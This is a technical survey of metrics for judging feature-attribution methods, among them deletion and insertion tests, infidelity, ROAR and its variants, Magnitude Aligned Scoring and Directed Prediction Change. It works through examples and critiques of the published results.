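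Changing components cumulatively can make the result depend on the order of the changes. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes a greedy search that restores the first input of an AND and discards it because the output doesn't change. Restoring the second input then brings the output back, so the search attributes the whole effect to that input. A deletion test has the same problem with an OR, since removing the first feature leaves the curve flat and removing the second makes it drop. Additive structure is easier to find, and *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) notes that removal reliably identifies both it and ANDs.

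Necessary and sufficient sets can't be completely unrelated, though. Suppose a sufficient set and a necessary set had no features in common. Removing the necessary set would leave the sufficient set in place, so the output should stay near $f(x)$. But by the definition of necessity, the output should also fall to about $f_\emptyset$. Both can be true only if $f(x)$ and $f_\emptyset$ are within $2\epsilon$ of each other. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* proves this on the condition that the sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added, or that the necessary set stays necessary. The paper recommends searching for one set with a low weighted sum of the sufficiency and necessity errors. If the weights are equal and the sum is 0.05, neither error can exceed 0.1.

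### Necessity depends on the input's margin

The two tests can disagree even when features don't interact. The logistic model from the deletion examples adds three contributions and a bias of −1. The contributions are 4, 2 and 1 for the far input and 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 for the near one.

| | Far: logit | Near: logit |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 6 | 0.4 |
| Largest feature removed | 2 | −0.4 |
| Only the largest feature kept | 3 | −0.2 |

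If we judge features by whether the prediction flips, the top feature is sufficient but not necessary for the input far from the decision boundary, and necessary but not sufficient for the input near it. The same additive model therefore acts like an OR far from the boundary and like an AND close to it.

In an additive two-class model, removing a feature flips the prediction if its contribution is larger than the input's margin. Keeping only that feature preserves the prediction if its contribution is larger than the baseline's margin in favour of the other class. Here the baseline's margin is 1 for both inputs, and the input's margin is 6 or 0.4. So a removal test mostly depends on the input's distance from the boundary, while a restoration test depends on the baseline's distance. A very confident prediction may have no single necessary feature for even a perfect attribution to identify.

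### Measuring information in bits

"Information" here means evidence the model uses for its prediction, not visual detail. A patterned carpet behind a dog takes many kilobytes to store, so it would count as informative under the Softmax Information Curve, but it may not help a classifier identify the breed.

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, measure instead how much the later layers of a network need to receive from each region. Their method, Information Bottleneck Attribution, adds noise to the activations of a middle layer, where each activation still corresponds to a place in the image. For an activation $R$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the later layers receive

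$$Z = \lambda R + (1 - \lambda)\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2)$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the activation passes unchanged, and with $\lambda = 0$ only noise gets through. The noise has the same mean and variance as the activation, to keep the input to the later layers within its usual range. For each image, an optimiser then adjusts all the $\lambda$ values to minimise

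$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_I$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the classification error, $\mathcal{L}_I$ is the amount of information passed, and $\beta$ sets the trade-off between them. The optimiser therefore adds noise wherever it can do so without losing the class.

The amount of information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, between $Z$ for this image and pure noise. For an activation that lies $r$ standard deviations from its mean, it works out in bits as

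$$\frac{1}{\ln 2}\left( -\ln(1-\lambda) + \frac{(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2 r^2 - 1}{2} \right)$$

This is 0 when $\lambda = 0$. For $r = 1$ it is about 0.64 bits at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 3.2 bits at $\lambda = 0.9$. Adding up the channels at each location gives the heatmap. Computing the exact amount of information would require the true distribution of $Z$, which is intractable, so Schulz and colleagues substitute a normal distribution. They prove that this gives an upper bound on the average amount of information.

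If a region scores zero bits and the network still recognises the class, the region is guaranteed to be unnecessary for the prediction, because the network received only noise from it. Schulz and colleagues state that the network might still use information from the region when there is no noise. For example, if a photo shows two dogs and either is enough for the prediction, the optimiser can keep one and replace the other with noise. The second dog then scores zero even if the network normally uses both.

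A region can also score zero even though it contains evidence against the class. On ResNet-50, the optimised noise raised accuracy from 76.0% to 98.4% at Schulz and colleagues' preferred setting, because the optimiser removed features that had supported wrong classes. Some of the removed regions must have strongly affected the original predictions.

Scores near zero are harder to interpret than scores of exactly zero because small amounts add up. The layer used in ResNet-50 has 28 by 28 locations for a standard input. If each location passed 0.01 bits, together they could pass almost 8 bits, and picking one class out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits. The safest interpretation of a low-information region is that the rest of the image is sufficient without it.

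Schulz and colleagues evaluate their heatmaps by measuring the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves. They follow an earlier argument that MoRF alone is inadequate because networks are sensitive to subtle changes, so changing a tile can disrupt the output even if the tile contains no meaningful evidence. Methods do well on LeRF when they find regions sufficient for the classification. With 8 by 8 tiles on ResNet-50, their method scored 0.572, Guided Grad-CAM (a sharper variant of Grad-CAM) 0.565, IG 0.401 and plain gradients 0.002, with random order at 0. The narrow lead over Guided Grad-CAM is weak evidence that their method is better, because they tuned it on this score and ran the others with their published settings.

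### Retraining on the top and bottom pixels

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, compared high- and low-ranked regions by training new models on each. Their measure, DiffROAR, builds on an earlier method called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which trains a new model on masked images because they look unfamiliar to the original model. ROAR doesn't compare top-ranked pixels with bottom-ranked ones, so it can't show whether the top-ranked pixels are more informative.

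The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model and rank the pixels of every image by the size of the logit's gradient.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top $k$ percent of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom $k$ percent. Set all other pixels to zero.
3. Train a new model with the same architecture on each copy.
4. Subtract the test accuracy of the bottom-pixel model from that of the top-pixel model.

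$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{Acc}(\text{top } k\%) - \text{Acc}(\text{bottom } k\%)$$

If the top 10% of pixels allow 70% accuracy and the bottom 10% allow 50%, DiffROAR is 0.2. A random ranking scores 0 on average, and a negative score means the lowest-ranked pixels were more useful than the highest-ranked ones.

Shah and colleagues averaged five runs for each model and level. On SVHN, a set of house-number photos, the gradients of a small fully connected network scored above zero at every level below 100%. On Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, they did no better than random at most levels. For residual networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, DiffROAR was negative whenever $k$ was below 40%. Networks with adversarial training, which adds small worst-case changes to the training images, had much better results, and allowing larger changes raised their scores further.

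A new model can use evidence that the original didn't use, so a negative DiffROAR doesn't prove that the original model relied on low-gradient pixels. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew which half of each image was informative. One half has a handwritten 0 or 1 and the other has an uninformative square pattern, in random order. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the pattern left almost every prediction unchanged. The gradients of standard networks still highlighted both halves, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

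They attribute this to "feature leakage", in which the gradient also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. When they always put the digit in the top half, standard gradients highlighted only that half. They also proved a version of the result for very wide networks with one hidden layer, using simplified data in which the signal appears in one of several blocks in each image. For this data, there is an optimal classifier whose gradient is equally large on all of these blocks. A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to changes in each pixel. Drawing a digit over the pattern would change the output, so the output can be sensitive to pixels there even though they currently contain no evidence.

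### When deletion does worse than random

In *AgroVisNet*, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small network to recognise diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd from photographs, with 99.52% accuracy. They tested two kinds of heatmap, Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++, on 200 images, and a random order on 50 images.

| Ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
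|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.356 | 0.932 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.340 | 0.925 |
| Random order | 0.225 | 0.902 |

Both heatmaps beat random order on insertion and lost to it on deletion. Mandal and colleagues explain that the leaf fills most of the frame and the evidence is spread across it. Removing one compact region leaves most of the diseased texture visible, so the highlighted region is sufficient but not necessary for the prediction. Random removal damages every part of the leaf at once, which would explain why it beat the heatmaps on deletion instead of matching them.

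But the random scores suggest another cause. If both tests used the same replacement value, a random order should score almost the same on each, yet the scores are 0.225 and 0.902. The tests almost certainly filled in missing pixels differently, as in the original versions by Petsiuk and colleagues, where deletion uses a constant colour and insertion uses a blurred image.

How the pixels were deleted matters because the network handles blur much better than noise. Across five levels of corruption, it averaged 90.4% accuracy on blurred images and 63.4% on noisy ones. If deletion painted pixels a constant colour, random removal would have covered the leaf in specks that resemble noise, and the network's confidence could have collapsed for that reason alone. Both explanations fit the scores. A fairer control would remove random patches with the same size and shape as the highlighted regions,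 which would disrupt the image about as much.

### Controlling how much text remains

Comparisons between attribution methods can also go wrong when one method keeps more of the input than another. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this in two existing metrics for language models. These metrics treat a token's attribution $s_i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as a probability. The sufficiency metric keeps each token with probability $s_i$ and zeroes it otherwise, while the necessity metric removes it with probability $s_i$. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the change, and $\Delta_0$ the distance when every token is zeroed:

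$$\text{Sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Necessity} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

A method that assigns higher attribution scores overall keeps more text, which makes the prediction easier to preserve. On IMDb film reviews with a Llama model, IG kept 18 words on average and random scores kept 80. Random scores got 0.132 for sufficiency, compared with 0.089 for IG, and beat every method except Huang and Chan's own, Grad-ELLM, which kept 62 words.

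Huang and Chan's correction raises all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average score equals a target $\pi$. For example, with scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, the test would keep about 1.07 of three tokens on average. If the target is half the tokens, taking square roots ($\alpha = 0.5$) changes the scores to 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, so the test keeps 1.5 tokens on average and the order of the scores stays the same. They repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the curve. With this correction, random scores came last for sufficiency on the same reviews and model.

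The table gives averages over five datasets, and higher is better throughout. Value Zeroing scores each token by the effect of zeroing it alone.

| Method | Llama: sufficiency | Llama: necessity | Mistral: sufficiency | Mistral: necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |
| IG | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.463 | 0.516 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 |

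On Mistral, all the methods clearly beat random scores for sufficiency, but for necessity they range only from 0.490 to 0.520, on either side of random. BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, skews the Llama averages for necessity because its values are between 1.6 and 2.4, while those for all the other datasets are below 0.82. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM's average falls to 0.55, slightly below Value Zeroing's 0.57, and random scores average 0.50.

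The methods beat random scores only when the target was above about one half. Huang and Chan can't say whether the models need more context than a few words provide or the attributions misorder the top words. There is some reason to suspect that the models need more context, because words can depend on each other for their meaning. In one negative review, the key phrase is "very little positive", and a test that keeps only "positive" would preserve evidence for the wrong answer.

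Huang and Chan also ran ordinary deletion and insertion tests on the three classification datasets, changing 5% of the tokens at a time. They recorded how often the predicted label flipped instead of how far its probability fell, which they consider more robust. They argue that Value Zeroing should in theory be the best possible method when the test measures probability, because it directly measures the effect of zeroing tokens, but that counting flips may weaken this advantage. Their argument for Value Zeroing holds for removing one token, but not for removing many in sequence. If either of two tokens is enough to support the prediction, zeroing one alone has no effect, so Value Zeroing would rank both near the bottom.

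In the deletion test, where more flips are better, Value Zeroing still came first on Llama, with an average flip rate of 0.286 against 0.231 for random order. On Mistral, raw attention weights came first at 0.302, against 0.238 for random order. In the insertion test, where fewer flips are better, DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those on a baseline, came first on Llama at 0.142, against 0.213 for random order. Plain gradients came first on Mistral at 0.140, against 0.224 for random order. On both models, different methods were best at finding necessary words and sufficient words.

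## Metrics that test the size and sign of the scores

Deletion and insertion tests use only the order of the scores, so they can't show whether an attribution gives each feature the right amount of credit. If three features contribute 4, 2 and 1 to a logit, scores of (100, 2, 1) or (4, 3.9, 3.8) get the same test results as the correct ones.

A ranking can also hide the sign of the scores. Some researchers rank features by absolute score, which puts strong evidence against the class near the top, and others rank by positive evidence only. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, tried both on ResNet-50 and measured each method by insertion minus deletion. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, scored higher than IG with absolute values (0.165 versus 0.080) but lower with positive evidence only (0.020 versus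 0.076).

### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, use the scores to predict how the output will respond to a perturbation. Let $I$ be the amount subtracted from the input and $\phi_i$ the score of feature $i$. Infidelity is the expected squared gap between the predicted and actual drop in output:

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(\sum_i I_i\,\phi_i - \big(F(x) - F(x - I)\big)\right)^2\right]$$

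Infidelity is the average squared gap between the change in output predicted from the scores and the actual change, taken over many perturbations. Lower is better. Suppose two features have scores of 3 and −1, and a perturbation lowers both features by 0.5. The predicted drop in output is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. If the output actually drops by 0.8, the squared gap is 0.04. Doubling the scores, adding a constant to them or reversing a sign generally changes the infidelity.

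The formula multiplies each score by a change in the input, so the scores must be rates. As *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) notes, a gradient has units of output per unit of input, while a contribution has units of output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a model that predicts future capital as $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$ from investments of 100,000 and 1,000 dollars. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar should go into the second investment. But the first contributes 105,000 dollars and the second only 10,000. Both kinds of score are correct, and Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing them separately. IG gives contributions, so testing it with the formula means dividing each score by the feature's difference from the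 baseline.

For a given distribution of perturbations, the best possible scores are the coefficients of a least-squares regression of the output changes on the perturbations:

$$\phi^* = \mathbb{E}\big[I I^\top\big]^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[I\,\big(F(x) - F(x-I)\big)\big]$$

The choice of perturbations therefore largely determines which method scores best. Yeh and colleagues prove that tiny changes to one feature at a time favour the gradient, and that a suitable weighting of random subsets favours Shapley values. If the only perturbation moves the whole input to the baseline, any attribution that satisfies completeness gets a perfect score of 0, including both IG and an attribution that gives all the credit to a single background pixel.

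Yeh and colleagues perturbed MNIST images of handwritten digits towards a noisy baseline. The gradient had an infidelity of 4.12, IG 2.75 and the regression optimum 0.51. The optimum necessarily had the lowest infidelity because it is defined to minimise it. The results for SmoothGrad-style averaging are more informative because it doesn't optimise infidelity directly. It lowered the gradient's infidelity to 1.84 and IG's to 1.52.

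In a test of the infidelity metric, 16 people used attributions to judge whether a model relied on a picture or its caption. They were right 88% of the time with the attribution that minimizes infidelity, and 47% to 53% of the time with the gradient, SmoothGrad and IG. Infidelity ranked the four methods in the same order, but this is weak support for the metric. The optimal attribution came from perturbing one half of the image at a time, which closely matches the question people had to answer. Each method also received only 32 answers, so the other three were about one correct answer apart, and all three were close to guessing.

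### Sensitivity-n

Ancona and colleagues proposed a related test that removes random subsets of features. Write $a_i$ for a score in units of output. An attribution satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every subset $S$ of exactly $n$ features,

$$\sum_{i \in S} a_i = F(x) - F(x_{S \to 0}),$$

where $x_{S \to 0}$ is the input with those features set to zero. When $n$ is the total number of features, this is completeness with a zero baseline.

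Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the methods they study satisfies the condition for every $n$ unless the model behaves linearly. One number per feature can't describe interactions. In the $x_1 x_2$ example, removing either feature or both lowers the output by 1. Scores of 1 each match the drop for single features but add up to 2 for the pair. IG's scores of one half add up to the correct drop for the pair but are too small for either feature alone.

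For each subset size $n$, Ancona and colleagues drew 100 random subsets of features, calculated the correlation between each subset's summed scores and the change in output when its features were zeroed, and averaged the result over about 1,000 inputs. Occlusion, which scores each feature by zeroing it alone, had a perfect correlation at $n = 1$, but its correlation fell as $n$ grew. IG had the higher correlation for large subsets.

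Correlation is a looser test than squared error because it doesn't depend on the overall scale of the scores. It also stays the same when a constant is added to all of them, since the total for every subset of size $n$ then changes by the same amount. For example, adding 10 to scores of 2, −1 and −3 makes them all positive without changing the correlation. Sensitivity-n, which uses correlation, therefore tests the differences between scores, and only infidelity, which uses squared error, would penalise the wrong signs in this example.

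Correlations can be very low on large image models. On ResNet-50, Murphy and Shrestha report about 0.02 for IG, roughly zero for the gradient, and only about 0.08 for their own method, Reveal-IG. These low values may reflect the test as much as the attributions. Yeh and colleagues argue that removing scattered pixels destroys little information because the surrounding pixels remain, so they remove square patches instead.

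### The size of the perturbation decides which method wins

The effect of perturbation size is easy to calculate in the earlier ReLU example, $F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$ with a baseline of 0. The gradient at this input is 0, and IG's score of 1, divided by the distance of 2 from the baseline, is 0.5 per unit of input. The table shows the infidelity of the gradient and of IG's per-unit score for perturbations that move the input towards the baseline.

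| Amount subtracted | Actual drop | Gradient: infidelity | IG: predicted drop | IG: infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.0625 |
| 2 (removal) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The gradient is exact for a change of 0.1, where IG is slightly wrong, but completely wrong for removal, where IG is exact. The two are equally accurate for a perturbation of 4/3.

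If the decision boundary again lies at $x = 0.5$, only perturbations larger than 1.5 cross it, and IG does better than the gradient on all of them. Among smaller perturbations, the gradient does better up to 4/3, and IG does better between 4/3 and 1.5. The test mostly favors scores that describe the model near the input when perturbations stay on the input's side of the boundary, and scores that explain how the prediction arose from the baseline when they cross it.

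The boundary matters here because the output changes near it but is flat at the input. In a linear model, the gradient correctly predicts the change in the logit on both sides of the boundary. But the output of many classifiers flattens far from the boundary, especially when the test records confidence. Noise of a fixed size may move some inputs across the boundary and leave others on a plateau, so an average over a dataset combines two different tests. Recording how many perturbed copies change class would reveal this.

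In a mix of perturbation sizes, the large ones dominate because infidelity squares the errors. If half the perturbations in the example are 0.1 and half are 2, the best possible score is 0.499 per unit, almost identical to IG's.

Infidelity also makes empty attributions look good on confident inputs. An attribution of all zeros predicts no change, so its infidelity is the average squared change in output. In a two-class model, a perturbation that lowers the margin from 10 to 6 changes the confidence by only 0.0024, which gives the empty attribution an infidelity of about 0.000006. A perturbation that lowers the margin from 2 to −2 gives it an infidelity of 0.58. Dividing a method's infidelity by that of the empty attribution makes the result easier to interpret, since a ratio above 1 means the scores predict the change less accurately than assuming no change. The ratio becomes unstable when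 the output barely changes.

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) prove a "no free lunch" theorem. For any linear explanation that is accurate on one set of perturbations, there is another set on which its error is at least the worst-case error of the best linear approximation to the model. They also trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from national statistics and perturbed the features each method ranked lowest. IG and occlusion were among the best methods when the perturbation replaced features with zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad were best when it added Gaussian noise.

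Part of that reversal probably comes from units rather than curvature. In the linear investment example, setting the first investment to zero changes the output more than setting the second to zero, but when equal noise is added to both, the noise in the second changes the output more. A different ranking would therefore score best on each test, even though the model has no plateau and no interactions.

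### Magnitude Aligned Scoring

Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, keep the deletion and insertion tests but penalise scores whose sizes don't match the model's response. Their insertion test, Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), works as follows:

1. Restore features to a blurred image in order of absolute score and record the confidence at each step. Rescale this curve to run from 0 to 1 without ever falling. This is the model response.
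2. At each step, calculate the share of the total absolute score that belongs to the features restored so far. This is the density response.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two responses at each step. This is the alignment penalty.
4. Subtract the average penalty from the average model response, then clip and rescale the result.

If the top 10% of pixels hold 60% of the total attribution score but restore 90% of the confidence, the penalty at that step is 0.3. In the deletion version, both curves fall, and the metric adds the penalty because lower deletion scores are better.

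In one example, Walker and colleagues compare two attributions for a photo of a warplane. The average response is 0.992 for a variant of IG and 0.975 for guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass. The IG variant spreads small scores over the background, so its penalty is 0.183, compared with 0.067 for guided backpropagation. Subtracting the penalties gives final scores of 0.809 for the IG variant and 0.908 for guided backpropagation, which reverses their order.

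Walker and colleagues report that MAS is about four times as sensitive to changes in an attribution as earlier metrics, and twice as consistent. To measure sensitivity, they added a constant or random noise to the scores and recorded how far each metric's curve moved. Adding a constant didn't move the curves for ordinary insertion and deletion, as expected. With noise, MAS's advantage varied widely. On ImageNet with a ResNet-101, MAS insertion moved by 14.65 and ordinary insertion by 14.17, but on a set of aerial photos they moved by 11.60 and 1.51.

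The consistency test measured whether a metric ranked the same three attributions in the same order across 5,000 images, where 1 is perfect agreement. On ImageNet with the ResNet, agreement rose from 0.378 to 0.678 for deletion and from 0.657 to 0.715 for insertion minus deletion.

MAS ordered the three ResNet attributions consistently, but this isn't strong evidence that it measures faithfulness. The attributions differed greatly in how noisy they looked, and a metric that only rewarded sharp maps would also order them consistently. MAS put guided backpropagation first, although Sarpong and Commey list it among the methods that failed earlier checks because its maps hardly changed when researchers randomised the model's weights. But guided backpropagation also had lower infidelity than IG on ImageNet in Yeh and colleagues' tests (0.15 against 0.24), so its high rank may not be entirely an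 artefact.

A bigger problem is that MAS compares the scores with confidence, which changes nonlinearly far from the decision boundary. The logistic model from the deletion examples shows the effect with an attribution equal to the true contributions (4, 2 and 1 at the far input; 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 at the near one).

| Features restored | Share of total score | Far: confidence restored | Near: confidence restored |
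|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Largest two | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average penalty is 0.17 at the far input and 0.01 at the near one, although the attribution is exactly right at both. A wrong attribution that gave the largest feature 94% of the total score and the second largest 5.6% would avoid the penalty at the far input. Using logits removes the problem in this model, because the restored shares then equal the score shares. Logits wouldn't help with signs, since MAS uses absolute values and treats a score of −3 like 3.

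### Directed Prediction Change

*The Directed Prediction Change* (Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025) adapts the usual MoRF and LeRF tests to test the signs of scores without infidelity's random sampling. These tests are deterministic once the replacement values are fixed, and the paper corrects a flaw in how they treat gradients.

Suppose a linear model's approval score rises by 2 for each unit of income, and an applicant's income is one unit below average. Replacing the applicant's income with the average raises the approval score by 2. A MoRF test counts this rise against the gradient, even though the gradient correctly indicates that more income leads to a higher approval score.

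Directed Prediction Change (DPC) multiplies the change in output at each step by two signs:

$$\text{DPC}_t = \operatorname{sign}(\phi_i)\cdot\operatorname{sign}(x_i - x'_i)\cdot\Big(F\big(x^{(t)}\big) - F\big(x^{(t-1)}\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^{(t)}$ is the input after $t$ replacements, and $x'_i$ is the replacement value for feature $i$. For the applicant, the signs are + and −, so the rise of 2 becomes a drop of 2 and counts in the gradient's favour. The original formula uses the sign of the perturbed feature, which would be 0 for a replacement value of 0, so this version uses the difference between the old and new values. The final score is a weighted area between the LeRF and MoRF curves, and higher is better.

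The correction greatly changed the results for linear models, whose gradients are known to be correct. The uncorrected test rated the gradient about as low as random scores, but DPC rated it clearly above the other methods.

DPC also requires less computation than infidelity. With 20 steps in each order, it needs 40 model evaluations per input. Iselborn and colleagues used 640 for infidelity on skin-lesion photos because smaller samples couldn't reliably separate the methods. DPC's median running time was 9.9 times shorter. Repeating DPC gives the same answer, but that doesn't make the answer more accurate, since it still depends on one set of replacement values. On these photos, each step replaces about 2,500 pixels and uses only the sign of their summed scores, so positive and negative scores can cancel.

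Iselborn and colleagues say that DPC measures the same property as infidelity with small perturbations. The ReLU example contradicts this. DPC replaces the whole feature, which lowers the output by 1. The gradient is 0, so it gets no credit, while IG has the right sign and gets full credit. With a perturbation of 0.1, infidelity ranks the gradient above IG.

The table shows the rank correlations between infidelity and DPC in the experiments. If the two metrics agree, the values should be near −1, because low infidelity and high DPC are both good. LIME, which fits a linear model to perturbed copies of the input, is listed separately because it had far more settings than the other methods.

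| Model | Other methods | LIME settings only |
|---|---|---|
| Credit data, linear | −0.71 | −0.83 |
| Credit data, neural network | −0.42 | 0.70 |
| Skin lesions, linear | −0.57 | −0.07 |
| Skin lesions, neural network | −0.42 | −0.64 |

The metrics agree moderately across methods but can disagree strongly about settings within one method. Iselborn and colleagues attribute these disagreements to outliers and to infidelity values too close together to rank reliably. Sampling noise could explain the correlation near zero, but it would not usually produce one of 0.70 in the wrong direction.

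They also count the LIME settings that no other setting beats on both metrics at once, and treat the small counts as a sign of strong agreement between the metrics. The counts were 9 and 21 out of 729 settings for credit data, and 11 and 13 out of 1,536 for skin lesions. Two unrelated metrics would leave even fewer on average, about 7 out of 729 and 8 out of 1,536, so these counts don't indicate agreement.

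Some of the outliers were LIME settings that gave every feature a score near zero. Infidelity ranked them last, while DPC ranked them above settings whose scores had the wrong signs. Iselborn and colleagues prefer DPC's order because users can easily recognise an empty explanation, whereas a wrong one may look plausible. Infidelity's order is also defensible, because an attribution of zeros predicts no change, and the settings ranked above it predicted the model's response to small perturbations at least slightly better.

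## What replaces the masked features, and how it changes the ranking

A masking test has to replace the features it removes, and the replacement can itself change the model's output. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, give the example of a classifier that distinguishes black cats from white cats. Black fur is the main evidence for "black cat", but painting the fur pixels black doesn't remove that evidence and may add to it. The classifier's confidence then stays level or rises, so an attribution that correctly ranked the fur first gets a poor deletion score.

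IG with a black baseline also gives black fur no credit, because black pixels don't differ from the baseline. In a deletion test that paints pixels black, masking the fur would change nothing. This would seem to confirm the attribution, but the two agree only because both use black to mean "absent".

Masked copies can also look so unlike the training data that the output changes because of the mask rather than the lost evidence, a concern Sundararajan and colleagues raised. Zhu and colleagues ran a standard detector of unfamiliar inputs on the images that deletion and insertion tests feed to ResNet-50. The detector separated them from real photos with a score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing.

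Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, checked whether the usual tests give meaningless attributions the worst scores. Averaged over three datasets and five networks, maps of random scores got a deletion score of 0.302, better than eight of the 14 real attribution methods, including Grad-CAM at 0.310. Random maps came last in only 2 of the 15 combinations of dataset and network for deletion, but in 12 for insertion into a blurred image.

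How much the replacement distorts the evaluation depends on the input's margin. If black patches reduce the margin by 3 regardless of what they cover, the prediction for an input with a margin of 2 flips under every mask, even one chosen by a worthless attribution. A flip near the decision boundary is therefore weak evidence about an attribution unless random masks of the same size and shape flip the prediction less often.

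### Retraining on masked images

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, which DiffROAR builds on, in 2019. The evaluator computes attributions for all training and test images and masks the top-ranked share of pixels in each. The evaluator then trains a new model on the masked training images and measures its accuracy on the masked test images. Lower accuracy means a better attribution.

ROAR's retrained model is accustomed to masked images, but it isn't the model that the attribution explains. It has its own decision boundary, so an input's distance from the original model's boundary no longer matters. Like the models in DiffROAR, it can also learn from evidence that the original model ignored. ROAR is also slow. On CIFAR-10, evaluating IG at all masking levels took over an hour.

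Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that processing an attribution can improve its ROAR score while destroying all its information about the model. In their example, two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, are independent coin flips, and the label is $X_1$. The attribution is (2, 1) half the time and (1, 2) the other half. ROAR removes the feature with the higher score. If it removes $X_1$, the retrained model can only guess, and if it removes $X_2$, the model can still read the label from $X_1$. The best possible accuracy is 75% on average.

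Replacing both attribution scores with their sum, then subtracting a tiny amount from the second, always gives 3 and just under 3, whatever the original attribution was. ROAR therefore always removes $X_1$, and accuracy falls to 50%. The ROAR score improves even though the processed attribution is the same for every model.

The trick works by luck, because subtracting the tiny amount from the first score would leave $X_1$ in every image and raise the accuracy to 100%. So the proof shows that an attribution can get a better ROAR score without being more informative, but not that this happens often.

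Song and colleagues' experiments suggest that this often happens with images. They blurred attribution maps, or replaced each score with the highest one nearby, without using the model or the photo. Across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three masking levels, blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and taking the local maximum improved it in 74. Many of the differences were small.

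Blurring can't add information about the model, but it may have improved these rankings by averaging out noise. That explanation doesn't apply to their other experiment, which used no attributions. On CUB-200, a collection of bird photos, they removed half of each image, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle. After retraining, accuracy was 71% with scattered pixels removed and 28% with a rectangle removed. Removing scattered pixels destroys little information, as Yeh and colleagues argued, so ROAR favours maps that remove compact regions, whether or not the original model relied on them.

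### The mask's shape can leak the class

Removing pixels can also add information, because the model can see the shape and position of the hole. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe a task in which a model must say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution highlights the object, which ROAR then blacks out. The retrained model only needs to detect which side the hole is on, so its accuracy stays high and the good attribution gets a bad score.

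They split the information that a masked image $\hat{x}$ carries about the class $C$ into three parts, where $M$ is the mask and $I$ is mutual information, the amount one variable reveals about another:

$$I(\hat{x}; C) = I(\hat{x}; C \mid M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C \mid \hat{x})$$

The left side limits the accuracy that a retrained model can reach. On the right, $I(\hat{x}; C \mid M)$ is the information the remaining pixels give about $C$ once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. $I(M; C)$ is the information leaked by the mask itself. The subtracted term is what the mask would add to the information already in the masked image. With a constant fill colour this term is close to 0, because the image shows exactly where the mask is, so almost nothing offsets the leak. In the left-or-right task, the remaining pixels give no information, but the mask gives the full 1 bit needed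 for a perfect answer.

To measure the leak on CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the black-and-white masks alone. With masks from one variant of IG, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on complete photos.

Their remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the mask hard to detect. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If the direct neighbours have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the fill is 0.5. Where neighbours are missing too, ROAD solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a model can't recognise filled pixels by their smoothness.

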